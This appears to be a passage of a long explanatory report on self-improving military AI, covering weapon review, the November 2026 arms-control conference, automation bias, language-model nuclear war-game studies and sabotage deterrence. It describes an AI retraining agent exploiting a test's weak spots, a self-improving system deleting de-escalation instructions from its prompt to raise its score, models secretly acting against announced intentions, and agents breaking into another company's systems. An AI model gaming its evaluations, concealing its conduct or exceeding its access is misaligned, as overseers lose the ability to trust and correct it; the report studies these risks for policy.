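If a weapon is retrained every night, a 30-day legal review can't cover each version, because 30 newer ones will exist when it ends. The reviewers could instead approve the retraining procedure, limit what it may change, and require a full review of any version that exceeds those limits. Small risks would still add up. If each night carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious fault that the test misses, the chance of at least one such fault over a year is about 31%.

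Freezing the model would remove that risk, but a recogniser that never changes may also become unsafe as enemies repaint vehicles, add decoys and start using civilian trucks. A legal review therefore needs an expiry date even for fixed software.

If an AI agent ran the retraining, it could try many ways of choosing data and keep whichever scored best. Versions that do badly only on untested vehicles would still pass, so the agent would probably find the test's weak spots faster than engineers do, even without intending to deceive them.

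### National rules and the Red Cross position

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires new verification and testing when a system changes after its initial operational tests, to check that its critical safety features have not degraded. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has explained that this includes changes due to machine learning. The engineers would therefore have to run regression tests on the drone each night, comparing the new version's performance with earlier performance. These tests are a safeguard, but they would miss the bus fault if they measured only the total.

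The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features of self-learning or continuously updating military AI systems have not degraded. The declaration isn't legally binding, and monitoring alone could reveal a degraded safety feature only after, for example, drones had attacked buses.

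The ICRC relies less on testing each update. In August 2026 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the attack. Under the ICRC's rule the engineers could not have labelled buses as targets, so that night's retraining would not have happened. A recogniser could still mistake a bus for a tank, which is why the ICRC also wants weapons to be predictable. The rule's military disadvantage is that an army would have to leave troop-carrying buses to weapons that people control.

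France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, under what a French defence official described to AFP as "appropriate control" by a commander. An update that gives a permitted weapon more freedom to act could move it into the banned category.

AI companies also set limits on the military use of their models. Varella recounts that early in 2026 the US government pressed Anthropic to loosen its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" when it refused. OpenAI then reached its own agreement, whose reported terms forbid using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If that wording is right, the government can weaken the protection by changing its policy, without changing the contract.

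### The Review Conference of November 2026

The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, and in November 2026 they had to decide what to do with the experts' report. WGCU reported that before the meeting, the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated they would oppose binding rules, and the United States had proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. At the conference's midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention works by consensus, so a majority could not impose a result.

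The conference ended with a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, possibly as a binding protocol, A News reported. Members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to binding rules was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

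For weapons that learn, this means the new group starts from a text that no longer mentions predictability. Two years is also a long time for software, since an army that retrains a recogniser every night would go through about 730 versions. If the talks fail, supporters of a ban could negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the Ottawa treaty on landmines, but the countries developing these weapons might not join.

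### Harm from predictable weapons

Some of the worst uses of autonomous weapons would be entirely predictable. WGCU reports that human rights groups warn someone could program a swarm of drones to kill everyone in a red sweater, or everyone carrying a poster. Such a swarm could be thoroughly tested and work as intended. Ukrainian civilians already describe drones hunting them as they shop, and those drones have human pilots. A rule on predictability would not stop an attacker who wants to kill civilians. Humanitarian law already forbids such attacks, but it is hard to enforce.

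Predictability still matters to armies that mean to obey the law. Suppose one weapon makes mistakes in 2% of attacks, all of them in fog, and another makes mistakes in 1%, scattered at random. The second makes fewer mistakes overall, but a commander can make the first much safer by not using it in fog. Predictability also helps establish responsibility after an attack, because an officer who attacks a market on purpose can more easily blame the weapon if it is known to behave erratically.

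Russia told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm of war and saw no need for additional restrictions. A recogniser might well make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. But that claim applies to a particular version in particular conditions, so anyone who relies on it has more reason to test each update and to limit the weapon to conditions like those in the tests.

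Another objection is that the Geneva talks concentrate on the weapon and neglect the software that chooses its targets. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called their scope "very narrow" for this reason. De Roucy-Rochegonde worries that a person who approves every strike may still only rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations.

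## Self-improving AI in command systems and nuclear decisions

People who approve a machine's recommendations without scrutiny are a problem throughout a command system, even in an armed force with no autonomous weapons. A command system is the people, procedures and equipment an armed force uses to find out what is happening, decide what to do and issue orders. AI enters it mainly through decision-support systems, software that gives commanders assessments or recommendations but does not itself use force.

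These systems sort satellite pictures and intercepted messages, propose targets, draft plans and watch for signs of an attack. Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes a program that the US military used in the 1990s to organise the movement of troops and supplies, but the speed and scale of today's systems are newer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people in a US Army corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a unit in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior US commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

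### How advice becomes the decision

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day to 20 officers who each work a 12-hour shift. If they do nothing else, they have about 14 minutes for each target. If an update doubles the number of proposals, they have about seven. Every strike still needs an officer's approval, but the officers give each one less thought.

Commanders can also decide in advance how much evidence is enough. According to Kahn and colleagues, early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to check each target proposed by the Lavender system were probably wrong. They add that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Setting such a level is a real human decision, but it is based on one version's ratings. If the next version rates the same evidence higher, more people will cross a 90% threshold even though nobody has changed the order.

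People also trust machines too much or too little. Excessive trust, which psychologists call automation bias, leads people to act on bad advice or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues write that when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

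Better software can make automation bias worse, because people check a consistently accurate system less carefully. Suppose one version gives bad advice 10% of the time and officers catch 60% of its mistakes, so 4% of their decisions are wrong. Its successor gives bad advice only 5% of the time, but the officers trust it more and catch only 10% of its mistakes, so 4.5% of their decisions are wrong.

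Training may help people judge how much to trust an algorithm's advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a target, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The cadets' trust was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. This is encouraging, but the cadets took the survey for a little course credit, without the pressure of combat, and the study couldn't prove that military training caused the difference.

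Armed forces also depend on companies for their models. The Belfer Center points out that smaller states can license a model they could never afford to build, but that their national security then depends partly on a firm's business decisions. If the supplier retires a model, its customers must either switch to a successor and learn its weaknesses from scratch, or keep running the old model without support.

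### Why self-improvement is harder to control in war

A command system that improved itself would have all the problems of a self-improving laboratory, and fewer people would be able to notice them. An army has much stronger reasons for secrecy than Anthropic had when it redacted parts of METR's analysis, and it can't publish its failures for others to learn from. The break-in by OpenAI's agents came to light partly because the victim, Hugging Face, noticed and disclosed it. In a war, the first outsider to notice a fault may well be the enemy, who would exploit it.

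When an army retrains its software on last month's battles, the enemy also supplies part of the data, for instance through decoys or false radio traffic. Roesner and Kohno corrupted self-improving agents using only bad practice tasks, and an enemy could try something similar. It could also behave predictably for months, until the system had learned to expect that behaviour, and then do something else.

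Switching the system off may be dangerous too, although shutting down does no harm in the off-switch game. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 20% chance that a new version has a serious fault, which would do 100 units of harm if the system stayed on. The expected harm from leaving it on is 20 units. In peacetime, working without it for a while might do 1 unit of harm, so she switches it off. During an attack, working without it might do 50 units, so she leaves it on, though she trusts it no more than before. Going back to the previous version helps only if the enemy hasn't learned to fool that one.

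An army can reduce this problem by keeping a manual procedure and practising it. But a system like Maven is appealing because it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, and an army that has let the other 1,980 go can't bring them back quickly.

The hardest problem is probably the lack of feedback. A coding agent can test its changes thousands of times a day, but major wars are rare and no two are alike. A command system would have to practise on something else, most obviously war games.

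### War games with language models

Researchers have used war games to study how language models behave in a crisis. In each simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first, some in sudden jumps, and none showed a significant decline in escalation over the two weeks. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

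Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and no model ever chose any of the eight that involved some concession. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

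When games had no deadline, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and always lost. When the scenario set a time limit, it used them in every game and won 75%. A buyer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it too cautious. Its opponents made the same mistake. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of threatening and then holding back, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. An accident built into the game then turned this into all-out war, which GPT-5.2 had not chosen.

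The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses many separate questions instead of a simulated crisis. The researchers varied the country and wording in 151 expert-written scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. On the escalation prompts, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. All five answers agreed on only 43% of these prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

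The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes cited them. They also found that restraint in one area didn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

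Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, reduced a nuclear crisis to one decision, in which the model advises a country that can destroy a defenceless opponent and win at once without any risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, the launch rate rose to 93% when the model was instructed to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37% when it was instructed to do all its reasoning in Japanese.

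The choice of model mattered just as much. When neither side was ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 launched in 33% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 93%. An army that switched between these models to save money could get very different advice, even though all three come from one company.

| Study | What the models had to do | How often they chose nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
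| Rivera and colleagues | Run a country for 14 days | At most 0.2% of actions for four models with safety training, about 7% for one without |
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against a rival | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses | Threat or use in 8% to 23% of answers, use alone in under 2% |
| Touchent | Make the last move in a game that a launch would win | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, language and scenario |

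These figures conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. Payne's games involved about 31 decisions each. If every decision independently carried a 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include it. Even at 2%, 47% would, so a model that almost always makes the safe choice can still be a dangerous adviser in a long crisis.

### What the games can't show

The language models' apparent aggression is partly a result of the games' rules. In Payne's game, the side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap. In Touchent's, launching is always the winning move. Touchent also presented the choice as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Touchent's experiment therefore shows what the models do in a game, and some of them might refuse to advise on a real launch.

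None of these four studies asked people the same questions. Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar war games tend to be more cautious, but Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'. The models also had no superiors to consult and usually no way to ask for more information. In practice they would advise officers, and an experiment without officers can't show whether the advice would change the officers' minds.

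The results may also be easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the Rivera experiment with one small model. Telling it to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

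Their experiment used one model and one starting scenario, and it didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims. The remedy added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, which is encouraging for an army that controls its prompts. It is less reassuring if the system rewrites its own prompts, because an improvement mechanism that keeps whatever scores best would delete those words if they lowered the score.

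Every model in these studies was frozen, so none of the studies tested self-improvement. But they do suggest what could happen if a command system used a war game to evaluate its own successors. With Payne's rules and the win rate as the score, the versions selected would tend to be the ones that escalate earlier and hide it better, even if nobody wanted an aggressive system. Designers could penalise nuclear use, but the system's behaviour would then depend on how large they chose to make that penalty compared with the penalty for losing a war.

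### Nuclear command

Nuclear command is the part of a command system that detects a nuclear attack, informs whoever may order a response, and carries the order to the forces. Jensen and colleagues list seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise keeps AI away from the launch order, but it doesn't cover software that reports incoming missiles to the person who gives the order, who may have only minutes to decide.

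Self-improving warning software is very hard to evaluate because real attacks and false alarms are both rare. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a real attack each year, and the warning system raises a false alarm once in ten years. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. If the system then redesigned itself and its designers believed that false alarms had fallen to one in 100 years, an alarm would have about a 9% chance of being real. But to be 95% confident of the new rate from experience alone, they would need about 300 years without a false alarm. They would have even less evidence about whether the new version misses real attacks, because no country has ever faced a nuclear missile attack.

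In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to be much larger and partly because he didn't trust the new system. An officer would find it much harder to doubt a system that had been upgraded many times and hadn't raised a false alarm in decades.

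### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary included the same point. The affirmation was the first step of its kind between the two countries, though it was unclear whether talks would follow.

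Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The article mentions no written agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

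The 2026 version covers more than the 2024 one, since it extends to all major operations. But it requires less, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by pressing a button after a few seconds' thought. The 2026 version is also Bessent's description of a conversation, so either side could later remember it differently. Neither version limits what AI may recommend or how often an army may update it, so a president who approved a launch within minutes on the advice of a self-modifying warning system would probably have complied with both. Neither version gives one country a way to check on the other.

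### Attacking a rival's project first

Self-improving AI could also cause a war before any army uses it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that a state would fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence because the rival could succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, which could hurt everyone. States would therefore threaten to sabotage such projects, which would discourage anyone from starting one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

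The sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bombing data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage is attractive because it requires neither a treaty nor trust. In Conitzer's game, a player who fears the other's process cannot stop it, but sabotage would give that player a way to do so.

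According to the same work, the arrangement is stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal allows. Recursive self-improvement strengthens this objection. In the growth model, an accelerating project and a fading one look almost the same for the first year, even to insiders with all the data. Software can also improve without visible signs such as a new building or a larger electricity bill.

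Intelligence services would therefore raise many false alarms. Suppose one in 20 large foreign projects is close to runaway self-improvement, and the services flag 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be dangerous, so if a state attacked all of them, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

Sabotage may also fail. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* sets out the assumption that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and at which an attack would still prevent smarter-than-human AI. The same assumption underlies MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium that states would enforce, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy a model whose weights have been copied elsewhere, or erase what the researchers have learned. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford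 also doubted that sabotage would work.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became too well defended for covert and cyber sabotage to work, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. AI that is good at finding security flaws could make sabotage easier or harder, since it helps attackers exploit the flaws and defenders fix them.

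Hendrycks and Khoja (*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025) replied that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. If so, states would threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and the useful work would be to make those threats less likely to start a war. That is a fair point against critics who show only that the arrangement is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable.

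If one company trains the most advanced models and also supplies the software an army uses to detect attacks, a rival's cyberattack on the company's training run could disrupt the army's software too. Officers whose warning system failed during a crisis would have to guess whether someone was trying to slow down a research project or start a war. States could reduce this risk by running military systems on separate computers and telling their rivals that they do.
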